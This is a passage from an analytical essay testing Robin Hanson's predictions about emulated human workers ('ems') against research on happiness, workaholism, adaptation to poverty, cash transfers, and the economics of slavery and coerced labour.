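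This result counts against the temperament premise. Suppose that sporting performance correlated with good mood at 0.3 across the population, and that elite athletes were the best one in 100,000. They would then be about 1.3 standard deviations happier than average. If 30% of ordinary people had symptoms of depression, only about 3% of these athletes would. The observed share is close to that of ordinary people, which suggests that the correlation is near zero in sport, or that mood stops improving with performance well below the elite level.

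Athletes have troubles that ems would lack, such as injuries and the prospect of retiring at 35, but ems might share the disappointment of falling short. Among 50 elite Canadian swimmers whom Thomas Hammond and colleagues studied in 2013, depression was twice as common in the top quarter as in the whole group, and within that quarter it was associated with performing worse than hoped. The top quarter is only about a dozen people, so the result is fragile. Still, top athletes often lose because they compete with one another, and ems competing with their equals might often lose too.

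Evidence about leaders and creators comes largely from biographies. In 2006, Jonathan Davidson, Kathryn Connor and Marvin Swartz judged from accounts of 37 American presidents that 18 had suffered from a psychiatric disorder at some time in their lives. Arnold Ludwig's *The Price of Greatness* (1995), which covers about 1,000 eminent people, reports signs of mental disorder at some point in the lives of 87% of the poets but only 28% of the natural scientists. The levels mean little, because biographers tend to dwell on suffering and a lifetime measure can count someone who had only one bad year. The difference between professions is more informative, because both figures are based on the same kind of evidence.

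A 2013 study by Simon Kyaga and colleagues used Swedish medical records instead of biographies, comparing nearly 1.2 million psychiatric patients and their relatives with other people. Apart from bipolar disorder, psychiatric disorders were no more common among people in creative professions overall, but authors had higher rates of several disorders and of suicide. Employers who copied the best novelists might therefore get troubled workers, while those who copied the best physicists probably would not. The em economy would presumably need more engineers than writers.

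The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth offers the most useful group for Hanson's argument, because researchers chose its members before they had achieved anything. In the 1970s, this American project began identifying children who scored in the top 1% on tests of mathematical reasoning at about 13. David Lubinski, Camilla Benbow and Harrison Kell reported in 2014 on more than 1,600 of them in midlife. Many had become professors, executives, lawyers or inventors, and on the whole the group was satisfied with their careers and lives. Brian Bernstein, Lubinski and Benbow found in 2021 that members of the study had above-average psychological well-being at about 50. That age also suits the comparison, since Hanson expects most ems to have a subjective age of 50 or more.

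These highly able people were neither unhappy nor worn out by success. But by 50 they also had good incomes, interesting work and, in many cases, families, which may partly explain their contentment. The researchers selected them for ability, which is only one of the things that determine output, and they chose one child in 100, a far weaker selection than Hanson imagines.

### Very happy or fairly happy

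If cheerfulness helped without limit, the most successful people should also be the happiest. Shigehiro Oishi, Ed Diener and Richard Lucas tested this in *The Optimum Level of Well-Being* (2007), using a survey of more than 100,000 people in 96 countries and studies that followed people for years.

People who gave their lives the highest possible rating were the most likely to have stable relationships and to do voluntary work. Income and education were highest among people who were slightly less satisfied. In the studies that followed people over time, those who had been moderately happy when young tended to earn the most later. The paper suggests that a little dissatisfaction leads people to look for a better job or another qualification, but in a marriage it leads them to look for a better spouse.

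The simulated agents showed a similar pattern, gathering more food when they were never quite content. Some of the pattern in the surveys may come from how people answer questions, because a person who picks the end of every scale will look extremely happy even if they aren't. The surveys' high earners were also well-paid professionals, who are far more common than one in 8 million.

The best earners were still happier than most people, so copying them as ems would raise average satisfaction. But employers who chose by income would pass over the very happiest people, and tweaks that made a fairly happy em blissful might lower its output. The happiest people do best in relationships, which would earn an em's employer less than ambition would, unless the work depended on a close team.

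### Workers who cannot stop

Hanson describes ems as workaholics, a word that covers two very different kinds of worker. Taris and de Jonge (2023), in *Workaholism*, trace the disagreement over its meaning to the 1970s. In 1971 Wayne Oates called workaholism an uncontrollable need to work, but in 1979 Marilyn Machlowitz called workaholics "surprisingly happy" people who do what they love and can't get enough of it.

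In 1992, Janet Spence and Ann Robbins measured workers' involvement in work, how much inner pressure they felt to work, and how much they enjoyed it. They found some workers who were involved and driven but took little pleasure in their work, others who were just as driven and enjoyed it, and others who enjoyed it without feeling driven. Most researchers now use "workaholism" only for a compulsion to work combined with excessive effort, and call the happier pattern "engagement".

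Workaholics and engaged workers both put in long hours and think about work a great deal, but they differ in how they feel when they stop. A workaholic is more likely to agree with statements such as "I feel guilty when I am not working on something". An engaged worker likes working but can enjoy an evening off. People with what psychologists call obsessive passion are a mixture of the two, because they love their work but cannot leave it alone.

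Hanson's prediction of happy workaholics would be less plausible if compulsive workers were the more productive kind, but so far they do not seem to be. A meta-analysis that Malissa Clark and colleagues published in 2016 found no significant connection between workaholism and overall job performance. Workaholics had slightly better career prospects but were also more likely to do things that harmed their employer. Taris and de Jonge report that later studies found either no connection with performance or a negative one. Among Norwegian nurses, workaholics were more likely to doze off at work and to harm themselves or others.

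Workaholism is much more consistently associated with poor well-being. Clark and colleagues' meta-analysis and a second one from 2018 link it to burnout, lower life satisfaction and worse physical and mental health. Most of the research measured workaholism and well-being at the same time, so unhappy people may have turned to work to escape. But one Japanese study that followed workers over time found that workaholics' health and life satisfaction got worse, which suggests that the compulsion causes some of the harm.

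According to a Canadian survey (Pinker 2008), about a third of Canadians call themselves workaholics. They are twice as likely as others to work more than 50 hours a week. Although they tend to earn more, they do not enjoy their work more and are no more satisfied with their lives. They feel compelled to work those hours. *The Economics of Workaholism* finds signs of the same compulsion among highly educated people with high incomes, who tend to postpone their planned retirement. Employers looking for successful people to scan would find many in that group.

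If these results carry over to ems, selection should favour engaged workers over compulsive ones. Research on personality supports the same conclusion. Workaholism is linked most reliably with perfectionism and probably also with neuroticism, and Hanson expects ems to be low in neuroticism. The link between workaholism and conscientiousness is weak and inconsistent.

But the reasons workaholics fail to outperform their colleagues may not apply to ems. A workaholic who works 55 hours and achieves no more than a colleague who works 40 could be held back by exhaustion and bad sleep. A spur that starts from a rested copy at nine in the morning hasn't slept badly and ends before the strain builds up, so its employer would get the drive without most of the fatigue. Nobody has tested workaholics under such conditions.

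Other weaknesses would survive copying. Some researchers think that workaholics quarrel with colleagues, set impossible standards and make projects more complicated than necessary to keep working. An employer paying for every second of a spur's time would soon notice the needless complexity. Compulsive workers might therefore lose to engaged ones in jobs that need judgement or cooperation, but do well in jobs where someone else decides when the work is finished.

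Taris and de Jonge conclude that high demands and a culture of overwork predict workaholism better than personality does. Competitive workplaces, in which employees constantly see how they compare with others, also encourage it. The em economy would have all of these features, so even ems whose originals enjoyed their work in an ordinary office might become compulsive after years of em work, unless their employers went back to an earlier copy.

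### Enjoying work or using it to cope

Hanson asked on his blog whether workaholics are human, in the sense in which we call people inhuman when we don't respect how they live. He rephrased this as whether the lives of the workaholics we know are worth at least roughly as much as typical lives, to within a factor of ten. One reader took him to mean that a workaholic's life is worth at least half as much as an ordinary one, and perhaps more.

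Another reader replied that the answer depends on why workaholics work. Those who enjoy it are having fun that other people happen to value, and their lives are clearly worth living. Those who use work to cope with something else probably have lives worth living too, but it would be better to cure the problem and let them work less. A third reader attributed the high productivity of the 1950s and 1960s to veterans who worked to avoid memories of the war. Others doubted this, and one asked whether front-line soldiers had been more productive afterwards than soldiers who had served behind the lines.

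In the surveys, engagement goes with high performance and compulsion apparently does not, which gives the optimists some support. One commenter's explanation, at least for creative work, is that employers get such work by finding people who are motivated from within and letting them act on that motivation, and that threats do not produce it.

One reader commented that many workaholics may be working to rise above other people, and that an emulated worker surrounded by billions of its own copies cannot rise far. The reader wondered whether employers would then prefer someone who enjoys work less but can accept being unexceptional. Surveys of human workers can't settle this, because the productive people in them still have others to outdo.

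A scan would also copy whatever a driven person was working to escape. Suppose Ines started working 12-hour days after a divorce, and her work keeps her from thinking about it. Every copy would remember the divorce and work just as hard. A day off would distinguish her from a colleague who simply loves tax law, since the colleague would enjoy the rest and Ines would not. An employer could easily run that test on a single copy, but it would have no commercial reason to prefer the colleague if both lawyers produced the same work at the same cost.

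## Adaptation to hardship and happiness in poor societies

An emulation copied from a rich lawyer would lose nearly all of the lawyer's income when it started work. If people get used to such losses, copies of a cheerful person would stay cheerful, as Hanson's harmless-poverty premise implies. Otherwise, poverty could cancel the advantage in happiness that selection had given them. Psychologists have studied this question by following people through misfortunes, and economists by comparing the rich with the poor.

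### The hedonic treadmill

In 1971 the psychologists Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell proposed that people judge their circumstances against a standard set largely by their recent experience. A pay rise pleases them until the standard rises to match, so they have to keep getting richer to stay pleased. Psychologists use the term "hedonic adaptation" for this return of happiness towards its earlier level.

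Luhmann and Intelisano (2018), in *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being*, describe a later version of the theory by Shane Frederick and George Loewenstein. In each period, the standard moves part of the way towards the person's latest conditions:

new standard = a × latest conditions + (1 − a) × old standard

Here a is the speed of adaptation, a number between 0 and 1. How a person feels depends on the gap between their conditions and their standard, plus a constant for things that are good or bad whatever they are used to. Suppose an em's conditions fall from 10 to 4, and a is 0.5 a year. The gap is 6 at first, 3 after a year and less than 0.4 after four years. If the constant is zero, the em then feels almost as it did before the loss. If its work is unpleasant in itself, the em never adapts to that unpleasantness.

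A spur that exists for one day has no time to adapt. It starts with the standard of the copy it came from, so the gap it feels depends on when the employer saved that copy. Spurs from a copy saved on the first day of poverty would feel the full gap of 6, while spurs from a copy saved four years later would feel hardly any.

The best-known evidence for the treadmill is a 1978 study by Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman. They questioned 22 lottery winners, 29 people paralysed in accidents, and 22 people who had experienced neither. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness at 4.0, the comparison group at 3.8 and the accident victims at 3.0. An influential 1984 review reported that the winners were no happier than other people and the accident victims no less happy.

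The second half of that summary was wrong. The accident victims were above the midpoint of the happiness scale, which surprised Brickman and his colleagues, but they were three-quarters of a standard deviation less happy than the comparison group. The average person in the comparison group was happier than about 77% of the accident victims. The researchers also questioned everyone only once, so they could not tell whether anybody's happiness had changed and then recovered, and 22 lottery winners were too few to reveal a modest benefit from winning.

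A much larger Swedish study compared winners of large lottery prizes with winners of small ones. *The Psychology of Poverty* (Haushofer and Salicath, 2024) reports that the winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives for at least ten years, and the difference showed no sign of shrinking. The effect on happiness was much smaller. Money therefore seems to have a lasting effect on how people judge their lives, but less effect on how they feel.

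### Losses that fade and losses that last

The German Socio-Economic Panel has surveyed the same people every year since 1984, so researchers can compare a person's life satisfaction, rated from 0 to 10, before and after a misfortune. In *Unemployment alters the set point for life satisfaction* (2004), Richard Lucas and colleagues used it to follow more than 24,000 people for 15 years. People who lost their jobs became much less satisfied and then partly recovered, but on average they did not return to their earlier level even after finding work.

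Replication Index's *Life-Events, Adaptation, and SWB* (2026) reports that later studies with better controls did not confirm this lasting scar, and that satisfaction stays low while people are out of work and recovers when they find a job. A newer German analysis, described in PsyPost's *Happiness and life events*, found only small, temporary falls. They were larger in the 1990s and early 2000s, when unemployment was higher and new jobs were presumably harder to find.

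Lucas also used the German panel to study disability, following 679 people for an average of about seven years before they became disabled and seven years after. Those with severe disabilities became more than one standard deviation less satisfied, and their satisfaction did not recover over time. Many of them were old and may have been getting sicker, which would hide any adaptation. Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee, using British data and a different method, estimated in 2008 that people recover 30% to 50% of the satisfaction they lose, depending on how severe the disability is.

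| Event | Change in life satisfaction | What happens later |
|---|---|---|
| Marriage | Rises | Gain gone within about two years |
| Death of a spouse | Falls sharply | Within about 0.15 points of the earlier level after seven years |
| Unemployment | Falls sharply | Stays low until the person finds work |
| Severe disability | Falls by more than one standard deviation | Little recovery in one analysis, about 30% in another |
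| Entering poverty | Falls by 0.2 to 0.3 points | No general recovery after five years |

People seem to recover better from a single bad event, such as a death, than from a condition that affects them every day. An em's poverty would be such a condition.

Luhmann, Hofmann and colleagues (2012), in *Subjective well-being and adaptation to life events*, combined 188 publications on eight family and work events, covering 65,911 people. Most events affected life satisfaction more strongly and consistently than they affected mood. Lawes and colleagues, in *The Impact of Unemployment on Cognitive, Affective and Eudaimonic Well-Being Facets*, found the same contrast when they asked people about their feelings repeatedly throughout the day. Becoming unemployed had no immediate effect on mood.

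One reason may be that the unemployed do not have to go to work. Andreas Knabe and colleagues reported in 2010 that unemployed Germans were less satisfied with their lives than people with jobs, but felt about as good over a whole day because they spent more of it on pleasant activities. Emulated workers, by contrast, would have a job, which makes people judge their lives favourably, but would spend their days on the work that makes an ordinary day less pleasant.

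People also vary widely in how much they adapt. Among 307 people who became disabled during one panel study, those who were moderately agreeable were 0.32 standard deviations more satisfied four years later than those who were moderately disagreeable. Hanson expects ems to be agreeable, so they might cope better than most people. But researchers have found no personality trait that reliably protects people against the effects of unemployment.

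An employer could test candidates by keeping a copy of each on subsistence pay for a few years and comparing their work. This would favour people who get used to poverty only if unhappiness reduced output.

Circumstances can affect happiness only to the extent that it isn't a fixed trait. In a meta-analysis that Luhmann and Intelisano cite, stable influences accounted for 52% of the variation between people in life satisfaction and 42% of the variation in mood, compared with 83% for personality traits. A scan of a happy person would therefore preserve a real disposition to be happy, but about half of the difference in happiness between people at any given time is open to change.

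### Remembering a better life

People born with a disability that limits their movement are more satisfied with their lives than people who acquire one later. In a study by Kathleen Bogart that Replication Index describes, whether people were born with their disability mattered more than how long they had lived with it, and those who had lived with an acquired disability for decades were still less satisfied than those born with one. The chapter's explanation is that people form their idea of a good life early and find it hard to revise.

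If poverty works the same way, ems are in the less fortunate group. Copies of Ines would remember being well paid, and none could be born into poverty, because each would begin with an adult's memories. Hanson expects most ems to have lived as ems for decades, which would give them time to adjust, but time was not enough in Bogart's study.

Ems might still adjust better than disabled people do, because everyone around them would have made the same change, while someone who loses the use of their legs still lives among people who can walk. An em might come to think of its original's wealth as people think of a long summer holiday in childhood.

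### Becoming poor in a rich country

*Adaptation to Poverty in Long-Run Panel Data* (Clark, D'Ambrosio and Ghislandi, 2016) tested whether people get used to being poor, using data on almost 54,000 people in the German panel between 1985 and 2012. People counted as poor if their household income, adjusted for household size, was below 60% of the national median. The study compared each person's satisfaction in poor years with the same person's satisfaction in other years, so the results do not depend on whether gloomy people are more likely to become poor.

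Living just below the poverty line lowered satisfaction by 0.14 points on the 0-to-10 scale, and living on half that income lowered it by 0.35. Clark and his colleagues then looked at 8,115 periods of poverty that began during the survey. Satisfaction was 0.2 to 0.3 points lower in the first year and stayed about that low for as long as the poverty lasted. Only women who had been poor for at least five years showed a partial recovery. That recovery came from women who were 60 or older when they became poor, and some of them may have been recovering from the death of a husband.

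In the 2014 version of the paper, Clark and colleagues rule out several other explanations. Fewer than 10% of the periods of poverty began with the loss of a job, so the effect was not simply that of unemployment. The pattern was the same when they left out the shorter periods, so it was not due to resilient people escaping poverty early. Any drop in income made people less satisfied, but a drop into poverty reduced satisfaction about twice as much as other drops.

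An earlier study of the same panel found that people adapt completely to changes in income within four years. Both results can be true, because few of those changes took anyone into poverty, and people may adapt to having somewhat less money without adapting to having too little.

Like Hanson's ems, Germany's poor face little physical hardship, since they have medical care and seldom go hungry. Their lower satisfaction must therefore come mostly from something else, which counts against the premise that such poverty is harmless.

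The effect is small, though. The standard deviation of life satisfaction in Germany is about 1.8 points, so even an income of half the poverty line lowers satisfaction by only about 0.2 standard deviations. In the worked example of selection, a correlation of 0.1 between productivity and happiness made the selected workers 0.5 standard deviations happier than average. If em poverty were no worse than German poverty, fairly weak selection could outweigh its effect on happiness. But ems would have far less to spend beyond their basic needs than Germans on benefits do, and would work much longer hours.

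### Rich countries and satisfied villages

People in rich countries are generally more satisfied than people in poor ones. Stevenson, in *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*, compares national averages from the Gallup World Poll, a survey that covers most countries, with income per person. The correlation between life satisfaction and the logarithm of income is about 0.8. Because the income scale is logarithmic, a rise from $1,000 to $2,000 a year goes with the same gain in satisfaction as one from $50,000 to $100,000. Within the 25 largest countries, richer households are also more satisfied than poorer ones, by a similar amount for each doubling of income.

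This relationship looks alarming for ems. Comparisons between countries suggest that each doubling of income adds roughly half a point of satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10. Falling from $1 million a year to about $1,000 means halving income ten times, so at that rate a person's satisfaction would drop by 5 points, for instance from 8 to 3.

But it is not clear what income to assign to an em. It might have $1,000 a year to spend and still live in perfect health in a house that would cost a human millions. Richer countries have cleaner water, better food and better medicine, and Stevenson thinks this partly explains why their people are more satisfied. An em would get the equivalent of these things almost free, so the relationship between income and satisfaction in humans exaggerates how much satisfaction an em would lose by being poor.

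Some people with almost no money are very satisfied with their lives. *High life satisfaction reported among small-scale societies with low incomes* (Galbraith et al., 2024) reports a survey of 2,966 people at 19 sites around the world, many of whom identify as Indigenous. At most sites, estimated cash income was less than $1,000 a year per person. Average life satisfaction was 6.8 out of 10, and at four sites it was above 8, similar to the averages in the wealthiest countries.

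Other research on such societies supports the same conclusion, though less strongly. *Subjective Happiness Among Polish and Hadza People* found that the Hadza of Tanzania, many of whom still live by hunting and gathering, described themselves as happier than Poles did. The paper also cites earlier fieldwork in which Inuit, Maasai and Amish people reported high well-being, with the most traditional group of Maasai the most satisfied. In *Happy just because*, a study of three Indigenous societies, people were on average only slightly more satisfied than neutral. When researchers asked them why, they most often mentioned health and, to a lesser extent, their social lives.

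The urban poor seem less satisfied. For a study published in 2001, Robert Biswas-Diener and Ed Diener interviewed 83 slum residents, sex workers and people sleeping on the street in Calcutta. Overall, these people's satisfaction with life averaged slightly below neutral, though slum residents were somewhat above neutral and people on the street were well below it. Yet when asked about particular parts of life, such as family, friends and their own moral character, they gave positive answers on average. All three groups were less satisfied than better-off people in the same city, but more satisfied than most outsiders would guess.

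### How these findings fit together

A correlation of 0.8 leaves about a third of the variation between countries unexplained, so exceptions are possible. Cash income is also a poor measure of what a village has. A family that grows or catches its own food, builds its own house and relies on relatives in a bad year may live fairly well on $500. A family in Calcutta with the same income has to buy everything and may have nobody to turn to.

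Part of the gap between the villages and the national averages may also come from the wording of the question. Gallup asks people to place their lives on a ladder between the worst and the best life they can imagine, which may make them think of rich foreigners. Galbraith and colleagues instead asked people how satisfied they were. The World Values Survey, which also asks about satisfaction, finds more poor countries with high scores than Gallup does.

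People may also use the scale differently. A villager whose neighbours all live much as she does might give her life an 8 because she can't think of much to improve, while a Dane would give the same life a 4. The economist Amartya Sen argued that people who have been deprived for a long time may accept their hardship with "non-grumbling resignation" and cut their desires down to what they can get. Their answers would then understate how badly off they were. Clark and colleagues reply that the German poor do not report getting used to poverty, so their answers show no adaptation to explain. But they could study only people they had observed becoming poor, and Sen is mainly worried about people who have always been poor.

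Sampling could raise the villages' scores as well. Researchers can survey only accessible communities that agree to take part, and these may be doing better than most. Young people who dislike village life often leave for the city. In places without doctors, some of the people who suffered most died before they could be surveyed.

Even allowing for these problems, some people with very little money probably live contentedly. In McGill University's *Survey of people living in small, rural communities around the world*, Galbraith says that nobody yet knows which features of these communities make people content, or whether they are the same everywhere. His colleague Christopher Barrington-Leigh emphasises relationships with other people and with living things. Copying could give an em companions it likes. However, small communities often also let people decide when to work, and an em's employer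 might not.

Countries rank differently in surveys of meaning than in surveys of satisfaction. In the data from 132 countries that Stevenson discusses, people in poor countries were more likely to feel that their lives had an important purpose than people in rich ones. Shigehiro Oishi and Ed Diener found that this difference disappears when they control for religion. Poor ems might therefore find their lives meaningful, but not because they are poor.

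### Giving poor people money

Comparing rich and poor people cannot show that money causes the difference in their well-being, because healthy or cheerful people may earn more. Trials of cash transfers avoid this problem by randomly choosing who receives money. Haushofer and Salicath describe a meta-analysis of 37 studies in low- and middle-income countries, with more than 112,000 participants. The transfers were worth several hundred dollars, adjusted for local prices. About two years later, they had raised well-being by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. Larger transfers had larger effects, and the effects shrank over time.

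A second meta-analysis included other kinds of help, such as livestock, housing vouchers and free health insurance. The average effect after two years was 0.09 standard deviations, and 0.15 for unconditional cash. Happiness, life satisfaction and depression improved by 0.09 to 0.13 standard deviations, but stress and anxiety by only 0.05.

These averages may hide large benefits for a few people. In Indonesia, transfers of $22 reduced the suicide rate by 0.36 per 100,000 people a year, or 18%. A small sum may matter far more to someone who is desperate than to a neighbour who is getting by.

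An effect of 0.10 standard deviations is modest, but poverty could do more harm than this suggests, because the recipients were usually still poor afterwards and may have spent much of the money by the time researchers returned. The small effect on stress and anxiety suggests that a single payment does not remove the fear of running out of money again. An em might benefit less than the recipients did, since some of their benefit came from food and medicine, which an em would not need. It might instead benefit more if it had a lifetime of financial security, which the trials did not measure.

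One trial gave poor families better housing, which ems would have in abundance. In El Salvador, Mexico and Uruguay, researchers randomly chose slum households to receive a small prefabricated house in place of a tin and cardboard shack. Replication Index reports that the families became much more satisfied with their housing and stayed that way. They also became more satisfied with their quality of life, but that gain had disappeared after about 28 months.

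The chapter suggests that people still appreciate their houses but stop thinking about them when they judge their lives as a whole. If this is right, a beautiful virtual home would be a lasting comfort to an em but would add little to its overall satisfaction. A reader commenting on *Superintelligence 18* made a similar objection to Hanson's picture of poor ems in luxurious surroundings, arguing that the benefit of escaping cold and hunger is fixed and that luxury can add only so much pleasure.

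Trials also test whether people mind when their neighbours get richer. Surveys suggest that people tend to be less satisfied when others like them earn more. In one Californian experiment, employees who learned how to look up their colleagues' pay became less satisfied with their jobs if they earned less than the median. But across four trials of cash transfers, the average effect on people who received nothing was close to zero. Since nearly all ems would be poor, few would have richer colleagues to envy, although they might envy the humans who owned the hardware.

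Haushofer and Salicath also mention evidence that poor people may benefit more from money if they have to do some work for it. Ems would at least have jobs, so they would avoid the idleness and loss of purpose that make unemployment hard for many humans.

### What is known about the past

No surveys of life satisfaction exist from before the twentieth century, so researchers infer how people felt from other records. In 2019, Thomas Hills, Eugenio Proto, Daniel Sgroi and Chanuki Seresinhe published an index of national happiness going back to 1820. They counted the words in millions of digitised books and newspapers from Britain, the United States, Germany and Italy, and scored each word by how pleasant people today find it. The index roughly follows survey results where the two overlap, and it falls during wars. An extra year of life expectancy is associated with the same rise in the index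 as a 4.3% increase in national income. Income has to grow a great deal to change the index noticeably.

If the index were reliable, it would suggest that poor societies can be nearly as happy as rich ones. But words change in meaning and popularity for many reasons. Hills and his colleagues tried to allow for this by checking words whose meanings had been stable. A more serious problem is the choice of books. Eitan Pechenick, Christopher Danforth and Peter Dodds warned in 2015 that Google's collection counts a bestseller and an unread book equally, and that scientific texts make up a growing share of it. Few authors in 1820 were poor, so the mood of their books is weak evidence about farm labourers, many of whom could not read them.

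Skeletons provide evidence about the poor themselves. Hunger or illness in childhood leaves grooves in tooth enamel and can make adults shorter. Height also shows that people with little money were sometimes well fed. Richard Steckel and Joseph Prince found that the Native Americans of the Great Plains were among the tallest people in the world in the mid-nineteenth century. But ems would escape hunger and illness, and bones can't show whether a well-fed person was anxious, lonely or tired of working.

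Suicide rates are closer to a measure of misery, but they are hard to interpret. The sociologist Émile Durkheim observed in 1897 that suicide was rare in some of the poorest parts of Europe, such as Ireland and Calabria, and concluded that poverty protects people from it. His theory would predict that relieving poverty increases suicide, but in Indonesia it reduced suicide. The regions Durkheim compared also differed in religion and family life, and officials in devout Catholic areas had reason to record suicides as accidents. Even accurate figures would cover only the most desperate people.

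The early Industrial Revolution is the nearest historical parallel to rapid growth with stagnant pay. Stevenson notes that output per person in Britain rose between 1760 and 1840 while real wages barely did. Life expectancy in England and Wales did not improve much until the 1870s, partly because industrial cities were crowded, smoky and full of disease. These conditions probably made people unhappy, but most such conditions could not arise in a virtual city, so the period provides little evidence about how low pay alone affects happiness.

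### The usual human condition

Hanson offers readers who fear subsistence wages a historical comparison. In a passage that Caplan quotes on Econlib, Hanson writes that subsistence living is historically "by far the usual case", and that it applied to almost all animals and to almost all humans until a few hundred years ago, and still applies to a billion humans.

Caplan replies that this would comfort nobody. If middle-class American parents learned that their child would live on a subsistence wage, they would feel worse on hearing that most animals had done the same. Hanson answers that he called the fact worth remembering, which is different from telling readers not to worry. Caplan accuses Hanson of presenting the em world favourably and then, when challenged, saying that he only meant to describe it.

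Caplan is right that a common fate can still be a bad one, since until recently parents commonly buried several of their children. But Hanson's comparison is some evidence against the idea that nobody could be content on a subsistence income, given how satisfied the villagers in Galbraith's survey were. Whether most past lives were worth living is a separate question, and neither wages nor happiness scores alone can settle it.

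The comparison is also inexact. In a comment under *Superintelligence 18*, someone who is evidently Hanson points out that most poor people in history were not employees. He meant this as a defence of poverty, because being poor does not require working for somebody else, but it also means that most of them lived differently from ems. A peasant often owed rent or labour to a landlord, yet usually decided how to spend the day and had little to do in some seasons. An em would have a deadline and probably a record of every second it worked.

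### Which of poverty's harms an emulation would escape

Some hardships of human poverty are physical, some depend on other people, and some come from having no savings. An em would be free of only some of them.

| Hardship | Would an em escape it? |
|---|---|
| Hunger, disease, cold and physical pain | Yes, unless someone added them |
| Bad housing, dirt and noise | Yes, at little cost |
| Being poorer than the people around one | Mostly, because nearly all ems would be poor |
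| Having no job | Yes, while its skills are in demand |
| Remembering a richer life | No, if its original was well paid |
| Insecurity | No, unless it had insurance or savings |
| Long hours | No |
| Little control over one's work | Probably not |

An em would escape the worst hardships of poverty, including hunger and untreated illness. These can ruin a life that is otherwise going well, and cash transfers do much of their good by relieving them. Hanson is therefore right that em poverty would be far better than the poverty of people living on Calcutta's pavements. The German results are a better guide to the hardships ems would still face, except that they also include the shame of being poor among richer people.

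Job insecurity is probably the most damaging of the hardships that remain. A 2002 meta-analysis by Magnus Sverke, Johnny Hellgren and Katharina Näswall found that workers who feared for their jobs were less satisfied with them (a correlation of −0.41) and had worse mental health (−0.24). Insecurity need not explain all of this, because anxious people may be more inclined to fear for their jobs. But a human who loses a job can usually fall back on family, savings or the state, while an em that could not pay for its hardware would stop running.

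Long hours and low control tend to make each other worse. Stephen Stansfeld and colleagues followed thousands of British civil servants, who had secure jobs and were not poor. They reported in 1999 that those with very demanding work were more likely to develop a psychiatric disorder, and that support from coworkers and control over their work protected them. A 12-hour day might therefore be tolerable for an em that could choose its tasks and stop when it was tired, but much harder for one that could not. Villagers with little money often have this kind of control, but an employer would grant it to ems only if it improved their work or made them easier to recruit.

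Insecurity may be the easiest of these problems to solve. The bookkeeper who costs $240 a day to run and earns 10% above subsistence has $24 a day to spare. At normal speed, it would have to save all of this for 300 days to afford one month without work. At a thousandth of normal speed, it costs only 24 cents a day, so the surplus from one day's work would keep it running for 100 days, during which it would experience less than two and a half hours. An em could therefore save enough to stay in existence quite quickly, provided that the owner of the hardware let it slow down, but it would need far longer to save enough to live without work at the same speed as its friends.

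## Forced labour and farm animals: high output with suffering

Unlike most of the people in these surveys and experiments, slaves, camp prisoners and farm animals have been unable to leave, so their owners have been able to pursue output without regard to how they felt. If owners got more output by making them suffer more, competition among the owners of emulated workers might make those workers suffer too.

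### The argument over terror

Hanson accepts in his book that employers might punish ems with pain, as many employers did in the distant past. But he infers that pain is a poor motivator for work in advanced industries, because employers there almost never use it now. Caplan answered on Econlib in June 2016 that employers avoid pain only because free workers would quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists, who could not quit and feared execution if they failed, built a bomb.

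Hanson replied that prisoners in Soviet and Nazi camps were not known for their output, and that threats of pain seem to help only in the most routine physical work. He added that nobody uses pain to motivate today's most productive people, and asked who believed that torture would make them more productive in the long run. Caplan answered in a later post on Econlib that he believed it would if they weren't free to quit: "I think exactly that." He said the camps produced little because their main purpose was to crush enemies. He thought research on motivation could not settle the matter because its subjects can leave.

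Caplan also argued that an owner who does not know what his slaves can do will set some quotas too high and punish people for failing at the impossible. If he threatened to execute everyone below the 90th percentile of output, he would have to kill 90% of his workforce. According to Caplan, an em's owner could avoid this by first testing some copies under threat of death, then ordering the rest to perform at their known potential or suffer horrible pain.

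Hanson's *The Future of Slavery*, on Overcoming Bias, summarises his reading on the economics of slavery. Under what he calls full control, the owner dictates each action and threatens pain, as in silver mines and cotton fields. Under mixed control, slaves decide most details of the work, seldom get hurt and keep some of what they earn. Owners used mixed control more often for domestic slaves and complex jobs. Hanson conceded that plantation slaves plausibly produced more when threatened with pain, even though they were worse off, and that full control would probably suit some em jobs too. He expects few such jobs, but 1% of a trillion ems would be 10 billion workers.

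The economic historian Bradley Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, pointed out that slaves made up from 25% of the population in Tennessee to 57% in South Carolina, not about 10% across the American South, as Robin Hanson's review had said. Bradley Hansen also questioned the suggestion that poor credit markets kept owners from turning slaves into debtors who worked off their price, since southern credit markets were well developed. If credit was not the obstacle, Robin Hanson's other explanation, that full control was especially productive on plantations, becomes more likely.

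Hanson gave his fullest answer to Caplan in Overcoming Bias' *Oarsman Pay Parable*. A boss who can watch each oarsman can whip whoever slackens. A boss who sees only the ship's speed has to punish the whole crew or nobody. If he learns only when the ship arrived, luck affects the arrival time so much that rowing harder barely changes an oarsman's chance of punishment, and even a terrible threat achieves little. Hanson thinks complex jobs resemble this last case and also give resentful workers more ways to do damage unnoticed. He accepts that owners would know an em's general ability well, but they would not know what it had noticed about a particular customer or file, so they would have to reward it for using that knowledge.

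Copying might partly solve the owner's problem. The owner could give one tax file in fifty to a second copy of Ines, which would add 2% to costs, and punish the first copy if the second found something the first had missed. But the check fails if both copies slack in the same way, and they probably would if they started from the same saved state.

### Work that needs effort and work that needs care

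In *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective* (1984), the economist Stefano Fenoaltea explained where slave owners used pain by distinguishing two kinds of work. Effort-intensive work, such as hauling ore, mainly needs exertion, while care-intensive work, such as pruning vines or keeping accounts, mainly needs attention and goodwill. Fear of pain makes people exert themselves, but it also makes them anxious and therefore careless. His theory predicts that owners will use pain and close supervision for effort-intensive work and ordinary rewards for care-intensive work.

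Several historical patterns fit Fenoaltea's theory. In the silver mines of colonial Potosí, unfree workers carried and ground the ore, while the skilled men who cut it from the seam were free. Slave miners in the Colombian Chocó gained their freedom unusually often. Fenoaltea attributes this to their work, since recovering metal from loose deposits took more care than strength. He also compares the value of the property a careless or angry slave could ruin. In the American South, the animals, tools, buildings and other property that needed careful handling were worth about $200 per slave, an eighth of the price of a prime field hand. An ordinary slave in a Roman vineyard could tend vines that had cost about five times his own price to plant.

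By this standard, most of the work Hanson expects ems to do is care-intensive, so the theory supports him against Caplan. But it offers Ines limited protection, because it gives owners a reason not to torture lawyers but no reason to make them calm. Fenoaltea's evidence concerns people in a state of high alarm, such as soldiers who are too frightened to use their rifles properly. Ines is tense because she might miss something in a file, and that worry keeps her attention on the file.

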